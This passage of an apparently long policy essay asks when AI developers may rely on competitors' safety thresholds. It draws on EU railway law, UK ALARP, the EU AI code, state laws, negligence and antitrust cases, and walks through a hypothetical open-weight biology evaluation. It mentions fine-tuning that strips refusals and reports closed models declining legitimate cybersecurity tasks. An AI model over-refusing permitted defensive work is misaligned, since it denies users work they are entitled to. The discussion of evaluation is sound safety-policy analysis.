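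The developer should also have a vote. If SAFA gave each member one vote, its three founders could outvote the first two companies to join, so newcomers might ask that changes to a threshold require support from outside the founding group. If the founders refuse, the developer should at least have the right to publish a dissent alongside the rule. It might accept the cyber floor, for example, but say that ten runs are too few. Readers would then know which parts of the rule had the signatories' full support.

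Independent measurement is the most important demand, because a common threshold is of little use if each company grades itself. In September, SAFA's planners were debating whether SAFA should test models itself. If it does, new members might have to hand unreleased models to an organisation their competitors set up. They could ask for a government institute to do the testing instead, as AISI already does with The Last Ones. A perplexity test would need access to the model from before safety training, so the evaluator should be able to run the test on the developer's computers.

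Finally, the rule needs a review date. The Last Ones went from unsolved to too easy for the best models within a year, so an annual review would be too slow for a cyber test. A review every six months would be safer, with an earlier one if most new frontier models cross the threshold. The old rule should stay in force until members agree on a new one, so that a company that wants no limit can't get its way by stalling the review.

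A developer can adopt the cyber floor without waiting for other developers to sign on. It only has to announce the number of test runs in advance, have an outside evaluator carry them out, publish the result, and say which safeguards it will add if the model succeeds.

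## What do regulators and courts say about relying on others' standards?

European railway law already states when a company may rely on someone else's safety work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives a company planning a significant change to a railway three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the changed system with a similar one (a "reference system"), or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and an independent assessor checks that it applied the method properly.

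### Conditions for borrowing on the railways

If a code of practice or a reference system meets certain conditions, the company can treat the risks it covers as acceptable without analysing them further. The table shows how each condition applies to an AI threshold.

| Railway condition | What it would mean for an AI threshold |
|---|---|
| **Code of practice:** the industry widely recognises it, or the company justifies it to the assessor | Other developers accept the threshold, or the developer can defend it without their support |
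| It is relevant to controlling the hazard in this system | A threshold for helping novices would not cover a design tool for expert biologists |
| Assessors can obtain it | An outside reviewer can read the tests and cut-offs as well as the published wording |
| **Reference system:** use has proven it acceptably safe, and it would still win approval today | The competitor's model has a good safety record and would pass current tests |
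| Similar functions and interfaces | The two models have similar abilities, tools and freedom to act |
| Similar operational conditions | The developers release and monitor them in similar ways |
| Similar environmental conditions | The two models face similar attackers and defences |

A company can use a code that lacks recognition if it justifies the code, but the code must still be relevant. The Frontier Model Forum's consensus on biology would therefore help a developer only if the developer's model posed the danger the consensus describes. A threshold that only one company uses could also qualify if the reasons for it were good enough.

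AI developers would struggle most to show that a model is proven in use. Suppose 20 similar models have each been public for a year without causing a catastrophe. If such models caused catastrophes at a rate of 0.15 per model each year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none (*e*⁻³). The record therefore couldn't confidently rule out rates below about one catastrophe per model every seven years, which is far too high a rate to accept. A clean record is better evidence about common harms, such as fraud, because those would have shown up by now.

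A company whose system differs from the reference system must show that its own is at least as safe. If neither a code nor a reference system covers the hazard, the company must estimate the risk accurately enough to support a decision. The cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues would probably fail this requirement, because the exposure it allows varies tenfold depending on the figure used for global damage. They have no estimate for biology. A developer can't assume that it will find an acceptable method for every danger.

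Under the regulation, a company judging whether a change is significant should count every safety-related change to the same part of the system since the last full assessment, so that it catches risks that grow in small steps. An AI developer that followed this rule would compare its new model with the last one it had fully assessed. Several modest upgrades could then trigger a new assessment even if none would have done so alone.

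### When good practice is enough in Britain

British law requires many employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means weighing each risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety, and its *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that inspectors can decide the great majority of cases by looking at established good practice.

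HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law in a particular kind of case, so a practice doesn't qualify just because it is common in an industry. The standards may come from a trade federation or be unwritten, but HSE must be satisfied that they take account of the risks to individuals and society, the costs, and what is technically feasible. They must also make clear when they apply. The Forum's statement on biology would have difficulty meeting that last requirement, because it doesn't specify how much help is "significant".

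Following good practice is the minimum, and it may be enough. A company that prefers another method must show that the risk is no greater. However, HSE may expect more where one event could harm many people and good practice doesn't fully cover the circumstances. The company must then follow whatever good practice applies, look for further ways to reduce the risk, and adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

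Releasing a frontier model fits this description well, since a single attack could kill many people and existing standards cover only part of the danger. A developer under such a rule would have to do more than match its competitors' biology threshold. For example, it would have to consider whether it could afford to monitor conversations about pathogens. When the possible consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is unlikely, so a developer would need to show that its safeguards work before arguing that few people will attack them.

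The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that good practice may not exist for some major hazards. Where good practice exists and is sufficient, a company can skip its own analysis of costs and risks but keeps its legal duty. HSE is reviewing these guidelines, whose main text dates from 2001 to 2003, so the details may change. They are written for workplace inspectors and don't set rules for AI models.

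### The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU has a reliance rule written for AI. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, which the code calls a "safe reference model". The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for biological risks but not for cyber attacks.

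The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Commission published the code's safety chapter in July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the code's full risk assessment, the provider found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The provider has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, tools and safeguards.
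3. The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date and quick benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
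3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. It must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

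The second condition for reference models is much easier to meet with a provider's own earlier models than with a competitor's. The code assumes that providers have enough visibility into models they developed themselves. It assumes the same about a competitor's model only if the provider has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. A system card would provide far too little information. Open weights would supply the parameters, but a provider might still lack details of how the competitor trained and tested the model. A commercial partner with access to the weights and the internal test records would be more likely to meet the condition.

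This preference makes sense, since a developer knows its own models best. The first condition is harder to defend, because it lets a model released before July 2025 serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment. The damage is limited, though, because a new model that scored well above the reference model would not qualify.

A qualifying provider still has to identify and assess its model's risks. But according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the code's text, the provider doesn't have to arrange independent testing before release for a risk where its model qualifies, or give outside evaluators free access for that risk afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also stop updating its report every six months. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six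 months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The code is much more lenient about protecting models from theft. A provider doesn't have to follow the code's security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A competitor's release is enough to exempt the provider, whether or not that competitor behaved responsibly. The reasoning resembles that of a marginal-risk clause.

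Elsewhere the code discourages providers from simply matching their peers. It repeatedly calls for "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice. Signatories recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and equipment, but each must still justify the risk levels it sets and explain why its own model's risks are acceptable.

### State laws: publish a framework, then follow it

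The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a law on frontier AI, leaves more to the developer. It requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as relying on transparency instead of direct rules about operations. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

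A developer therefore has to explain what it does with industry standards, but it chooses its own thresholds. It can face a civil penalty for failing to publish a compliant framework or for not following the one it published. Setting a threshold too high is not in itself a violation.

Suppose one company promises not to release a model that adds more than five percentage points of uplift, then releases one that adds six. Another sets its limit at 20 points and releases a model that adds 15. Only the first company has broken its framework, although the second company's model is more dangerous. A developer that copies a competitor's strict threshold into its framework takes on a legal risk it could avoid by copying a looser one.

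The penalty may be too small to affect that choice much. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for the smallest company the duty covers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to publish their frameworks, comply with them, and describe "in detail" how they handle industry standards. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that developers must review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. These justifications would help competitors interpret the changes.

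New York may also become stricter without passing another law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. Until the office uses that power, a developer's main legal danger is again breaking its own framework. Illinois's SB 315 may differ in what it requires on industry standards and in whether it penalises a weak framework, so a developer it covers should check both.

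Copying a competitor could also leave a gap in what a framework covers. Anterola and colleagues note that California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the states' definition but fall well below OpenAI's. A developer that borrowed OpenAI's definition would need to add to it to meet its legal duties.

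*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should go further than SB 53 and let agencies set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from industry commitments. That would remove the reward for writing a weak framework, but it would also give more influence to the companies whose commitments the agencies drew on.

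### The tugs without radios

A developer that complies with these laws could still face a negligence claim if its model contributed to an attack. American courts have long held that doing what everyone else does is not a complete defence.

The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver to pick up the weather warnings that led other tugs on the route to take shelter. The tugs' owners could point out that few companies supplied their tugs with radios.

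Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide what care the law requires. Radios were cheap and reliable, and the danger was obvious.

In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand put the comparison into a formula. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when:

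*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* is the reduction. A $5 million monitoring system that cut the chance of an attack causing $1 billion in losses by one percentage point would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A developer that left it out would be negligent by this formula even if no competitor had one.

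A developer that only matches its peers is therefore in the strongest legal position when no cheap, effective alternative exists. That position weakens each time a competitor publishes one. For example, after OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, a company that still trained similar agents with open internet access could hardly claim that nobody knew of the danger or the remedy.

It's uncertain how far courts would extend *The T.J. Hooper* to AI. A victim would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care and that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, which is hard to show if a criminal could have used another model. American courts have traditionally deferred more to common practice in medicine than in other fields, and developers might argue that setting thresholds takes similar expertise. That argument would be stronger if developers had an agreed body of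 professional knowledge.

### What competitors may agree on

Negligence law gives developers a reason to learn from one another, but competition law limits what they can agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Courts are harshest on agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. For most other cooperation, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

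| What developers might do together | Likely legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test methods or run each other's tests | Low | Each company still decides what to build and sell |
| Warn one another about attacks and software flaws | Low | The warnings needn't include prices or business plans |
| Accept a minimum safety threshold, with freedom to be stricter | Moderate | The rule could shut out companies that had no say in it |
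| Exchange secret release dates or training plans | High | Each company could hold back once it knew its rivals' plans |
| Agree to pause training, delay releases or cap capabilities | Highest | Customers would lose better products and the competition to make them |

The European Commission made a similar distinction in a case about diesel cars. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing it. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans exhaust fumes, and so avoided competing to clean them better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks. Among AI developers, a shared test format would resemble the filler neck, while an agreement not to exceed a certain level of protection would resemble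 the agreement on tank sizes. Such an agreement would be harder to defend than a minimum that companies could exceed.

A good motive doesn't necessarily make an agreement among competitors legal either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because competitors can't decide for their customers that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to stop at a particular perplexity score would face a similar objection, even if they sincerely feared the consequences of going further. Any of them could stop alone without breaking this rule, as Anthropic plans to do with its 14-day waiting period.

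The way companies write a standard also matters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel electrical pipe could be sued for packing a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic pipe. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised the same concern in September 2026, accusing the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. A standards body that gave companies like Cohere a real vote would be easier to defend in court.

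Developers probably don't need an exemption from competition law to publish tests or to set a minimum through an open process. The case for an exemption is much stronger if they want to agree on pauses or limits, because each company would otherwise risk a lawsuit for honouring the agreement. The lawsuit accusing four companies of coordinating to slow AI development shows that this risk is real, even if the claim fails.

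Encouragement from the White House wouldn't remove the antitrust risk of agreeing on safety thresholds. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme didn't give the companies immunity. Developers would need legislation, or at least a letter from the Department of Justice saying that it didn't intend to challenge their plan, though such a letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

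The main argument against an antitrust exemption is that the largest companies could use it to protect themselves from smaller ones, with safety as the excuse. A narrow exemption would reduce this danger. In 2015, Congress passed one for companies that share information about cyber threats, but it did not allow them to fix prices or divide up markets. An exemption for AI could similarly cover only a specific pause, for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision. Congress could also set the safety limit itself, so that developers would not need to agree with one another.

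## How should a developer decide whether to adopt, adapt or refuse?

A developer that independently adopts a competitor's published threshold, with no agreement between the two companies, avoids most of the antitrust risk, but it still has to decide whether the threshold suits it. Doctors face a similar decision when they want to use a treatment guideline written for another country. They have a method for this called GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, which combines the words adoption, adaptation and development.

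Users of the method start with the evidence and judgements behind a recommendation and check whether the judgements hold where they work. If so, they can adopt it, according to *European Network for Optimization of Veterinary Antimicrobial Therapy (ENOVAT) guidelines*, which covers respiratory disease in cattle. If local risks, costs or values differ, they can adapt it and record why. If no suitable recommendation exists, they write a new one.

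Medical panels can usually read the evidence before they choose, but AI developers often can't because their competitors keep much of it secret. The procedure below therefore adds a rule for what developers should do while they wait for it. Steps marked "reasoning" in the last column of the table don't come from a published procedure and are only as sound as the arguments for them.

| Step | Why the developer needs it | What the step rests on |
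|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the layer to borrow | A good threshold can come with a poor test, or with safeguards the developer can't use | Reasoning from how OpenAI's framework is built |
| 2. Ask whether the competitor is stricter or looser | The answer determines whether checking must come before adoption | Reasoning |
| 3. Judge how independent the agreement is | Five copies of one judgement are worth no more than the original | Goldman and others on trusting experts |
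| 4. Grade the evidence | A popular rule may rest on a weak trial, or on nothing published | Medical guideline practice |
| 5. Compare deployments | The same ability can do more harm when more people can use and modify the model | Medical guideline practice, European railway law, and Tse and colleagues on open weights |
| 6. Calibrate the tests | A different harness or token budget can change the score | Reasoning from published test results |
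| 7. Choose an outcome for each layer | A developer that must take or leave the whole package loses its good parts | Medical guideline practice for adopting and adapting; Anterola and colleagues for minimums; reasoning for time limits |
| 8. Record what would reverse the decision | A temporary guess can otherwise become permanent | Medical guideline practice and the STREAM reporting standard |

### Why a stricter rule can come before the checks

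Suppose a competitor has a stricter rule than the developer's own, and checking the reasons for it will take two months. Following the rule in the meantime would cost $4 million. If the rule is right, ignoring it for those two months would cause $50 million in expected harm. If it is wrong, ignoring it would do no harm. With *p* as the chance that the rule is right, the developer should follow it while it checks if:

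*p* × $50 million > $4 million, so *p* > 8%

A developer can therefore doubt a competitor's rule quite strongly and still have good reason to follow it for two months.

Now suppose the competitor's rule is looser, and the developer would save $4 million by switching to it before checking. If the looser rule is wrong, switching causes the same $50 million in expected harm. Switching is worthwhile only if the chance that the rule is wrong is below 8%, so the developer would have to be more than 92% sure that it is right. If five companies had all copied one judgement with a 70% chance of being right, their agreement would justify adopting a stricter rule for two months, but not adopting a looser one.

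This asymmetry depends on the sizes of the two mistakes. If following the stricter rule cost $40 million, the developer would need to be 80% sure the rule was right before adopting it, but only 20% sure of a looser one. The asymmetry disappears when the cost of following a rule reaches half the harm it might prevent. The 8% also assumes that the rule would prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, the developer would need to be more than 16% sure it was right.

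A second argument for the asymmetry is that a developer can drop an unnecessary precaution after two months, but can't undo an attack or take back published weights.

### What a stricter rule can cost

Strict rules also harm people who use a model for good purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that a preview of Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 82% on a cybersecurity test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% after declining some tasks. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral argues that defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and that closed models' filters can block this work. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to closed models, but the scores support it.

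A developer should count its users' losses as part of the cost of a rule. If following the rule cost the developer $4 million and its legitimate users another $6 million, the chance that the rule is right would have to exceed 20% to justify following it.

Temporary rules also tend to stay in place. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biology threshold in May 2025, and Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic was still treating its new models that way in April 2026. This may have been right, since the later models were more capable, but the precaution had lasted almost a year without a firm finding to support it.

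A developer can include this danger in the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rule stays in force for another year even after the check finds it wrong, at the same $2 million a month. That adds an expected $12 million to the cost of adopting a wrong rule, so the developer should adopt only if:

*p* × $50 million > $4 million + (1 − *p*) × $12 million, so *p* > 26%

An expiry date brings the figure back towards 8%, as long as someone must publish a reason for any extension. The date should force a decision about whether to keep the safeguard, rather than end it automatically while its check is unfinished.

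A borrowed test can do more lasting damage if it replaces a better one. Suppose a developer's own test misses 20% of dangerous models and the competitors' test misses 40%. Switching tests would double the number of dangerous models that get through. If the developer ran both tests and acted when either one flagged a model, it would miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4), as long as the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, but it would also get more false alarms. The case for adopting a stricter rule early therefore applies only to rules that a developer adds to its own. A developer that swaps one test for another can't know which is stricter until it has compared them.

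### An open-weight release, step by step

Rowan, a hypothetical mid-sized company, is about to publish the weights of a new model. Its current biology rule allows it to release any model that refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests.

Three larger competitors, which offer their models only through their own interfaces, share a different rule. They strengthen their safeguards if a model can significantly help people with limited scientific training make a biological weapon. They also share two tests: a set of 200 virology questions with a 60% cut-off, and a set of written planning tasks.

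**Layer.** Rowan wants the threshold, the tests and the cut-off. It can't use its competitors' safeguards, which work only on hosted models.

The competitors' threshold is stricter than Rowan's rule, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. Rowan can therefore adopt it at once. The 60% cut-off is harder to classify, because the competitors chose it for models that they host and monitor, and it may be too lax for open weights. Rowan decides to treat a score above 60% as a reason to stop, but not to treat a lower score as permission to publish.

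**Independence.** Two of the competitors rely on the same expert panel and the third ran its own trial, so Rowan counts roughly two separate judgements. That is enough for a two-month precaution, but Rowan would need to examine more closely how the competitors came to agree before using the cut-off to justify a release.

Rowan asks two biologists who haven't seen the competitors' cut-off to propose their own. A medical panel took a similar precaution when it adapted an American guideline on rheumatoid arthritis for the Eastern Mediterranean. According to *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline*, the organisers withheld the original recommendations until the panel had settled its own. The panel rated the evidence for three recommendations as very low, where the American guideline had rated it low.

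Rowan's biologists find reasonable support for worrying about novices, but no published reason for choosing 60%. They also find that the competitors' tests barely cover obtaining materials and releasing a weapon, the practical stages where Anterola and colleagues think most attackers would fail. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a model helps with these stages, as well as with ideas and troubleshooting.

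**Deployment.** Rowan couldn't turn users away as its competitors can, because anyone could get its model's weights. Tse and colleagues divide the possible users into ordinary people who rely on published tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A threshold that covers only help to novices would leave out some of the people most able to modify Rowan's model, so Rowan adds a threshold for help to trained biologists.

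Rowan first checks its test set-up by running the virology questions on an open-weight model with a published score of 40%. The model scores 38%, within the five-point difference Rowan had decided to accept, so the set-up seems sound. Rowan then tests its own model twice, once as it plans to release it and once after training it to be as dangerous as possible.

OpenAI did something similar before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the model, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

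Rowan's results are less comfortable:

| Version of Rowan's model | Score on 200 questions | 95% interval | Below the 60% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Rowan plans to release it | 44% | 37–51% | Yes |
| After malicious fine-tuning | 55% | 48–62% | Rowan can't be sure |

A competitor that tested only the first version would conclude that the model was well below the cut-off. Rowan can't draw that conclusion, because other people could produce the second version.

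Rowan might reply that a similar open-weight model is already available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked first whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High, and then whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both. Rowan can't yet answer the second question, because the other model's 40% came from a version that nobody had fine-tuned for biology. Since the argument favors a looser rule, Rowan has to fine-tune that model with equal effort before using the argument.

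**Outcome.** Rowan chooses separately for each part of its competitors' rule:

| Outcome | When it fits | What Rowan applies it to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt as it stands | The reasons hold and the developer's situation is the same | The rules for grading answers, so that scores stay comparable |
| Adopt as a minimum | The rule is sound but may not go far enough | The threshold for help to novices, to which Rowan adds its own for experts |
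| Adopt for a limited time | The rule is stricter and the developer hasn't finished checking it | The 60% cut-off, as a reason to stop |
| Adapt | The reasons hold but the developer's situation differs | The tests, which Rowan runs on the fine-tuned model and extends to practical stages |
| Refuse, with published reasons | The reasons fail or don't apply | The hosted safeguards, as grounds for publishing weights |

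Rowan postpones publishing the weights and offers the model through a monitored interface for two months. If the delay costs $4 million, the case for waiting is stronger than in the earlier calculation, because the harm from publishing by mistake wouldn't stop after two months.

**Reversal.** Before the two months begin, Rowan writes down what would change its mind. It will publish the weights if outside biologists find that the fine-tuned model gives little help with the practical stages, and if either of two other things happens:

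- A larger test puts the fine-tuned model clearly below a cut-off that Rowan can justify for open weights. With 800 questions, a score of 55% would have an interval of about 52% to 58%.
- An existing open-weight model, fine-tuned with equal effort, proves at least as capable on all the tests.

The developer will offer the model only through its interface if the biologists find that the model gives substantial practical help that people can't already get from other open models. It will also repeat the affected tests if it changes the training data, the tools or the way it releases the model, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

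Rowan still doesn't know why its competitors chose 60%, or how much lower the cut-off should be for open weights. It could measure its own model better with more test questions, but that wouldn't settle either point. If it can't find a defensible number in two months, it should say so publicly and set a new date.

Thinking Machines, a real company, took a similar course in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it tested its Inkling models before publishing their weights. The company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested the models, including one that tested for weapons and cyber risks. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it launched the larger model while still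 holding back the smaller one's weights until testing was complete. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, which is also Rowan's hardest problem.

### What a small developer can do

A company with no biologists can't carry out most of these checks. It can still adopt stricter rules temporarily and refuse looser ones, but without a way to finish the checks it might have to keep a mistaken rule for years.

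A developer with a small budget can at least start from existing work. METR (2025) released a sample safety framework into the public domain, with a section on relying on "similarly safe or safer models". METR warns that the text includes placeholders and isn't necessarily its idea of a good framework, so a company that published it unchanged would have a policy with no reasons to support it. Experience in medicine suggests that adapting someone else's work is practical with limited resources. Cabaluna, in *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations*, reports that the method was feasible where resources were scarce and helped the panel identify where Philippine conditions called for changes.

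Several small companies can split the cost of reviewing a test they all want to use. Six companies sharing a $600,000 review, for example, would pay $100,000 each. Each would still have to test its own models, which is expensive for open-weight models because fine-tuning takes a lot of computing. Casper and colleagues call for shared infrastructure that could evaluate many models at once. In biology, Anterola and colleagues describe a European consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that is trying to make test scores better reflect real risk. Companies that share a review should count it as one piece of evidence.

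Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides information from biology tests into what companies should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. A small company outside those expert networks may never see the evidence it most needs, but it can ask a government institute to examine that evidence or test the company's model.

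Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* reports that Mistral planned to have security experts and government authorities test a less restricted version of Large 4 before its public release on 27 October 2026. An institute may not have time to test every small company's models, though. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry on the EU's code, notes that a company may skip outside evaluation if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The company would still comply with the code, but it would learn nothing about its model by skipping the evaluation.

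A small company can also give itself more time by widening access gradually, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which customers fine-tune a hosted model, because the company can still cut off anyone who misuses it. Thinking Machines sells this kind of service and so benefits from the advice, but it suits a company that needs customers before it can afford more tests.

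Many small companies won't need all of this. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation for open-weight models well below the frontier. A company should confirm that its model is that far below before relying on this advice, because open models can be closer to the frontier than their developers' size suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. If a small company's model comes that close and nobody qualified will test it, the company should keep the model on its own servers.
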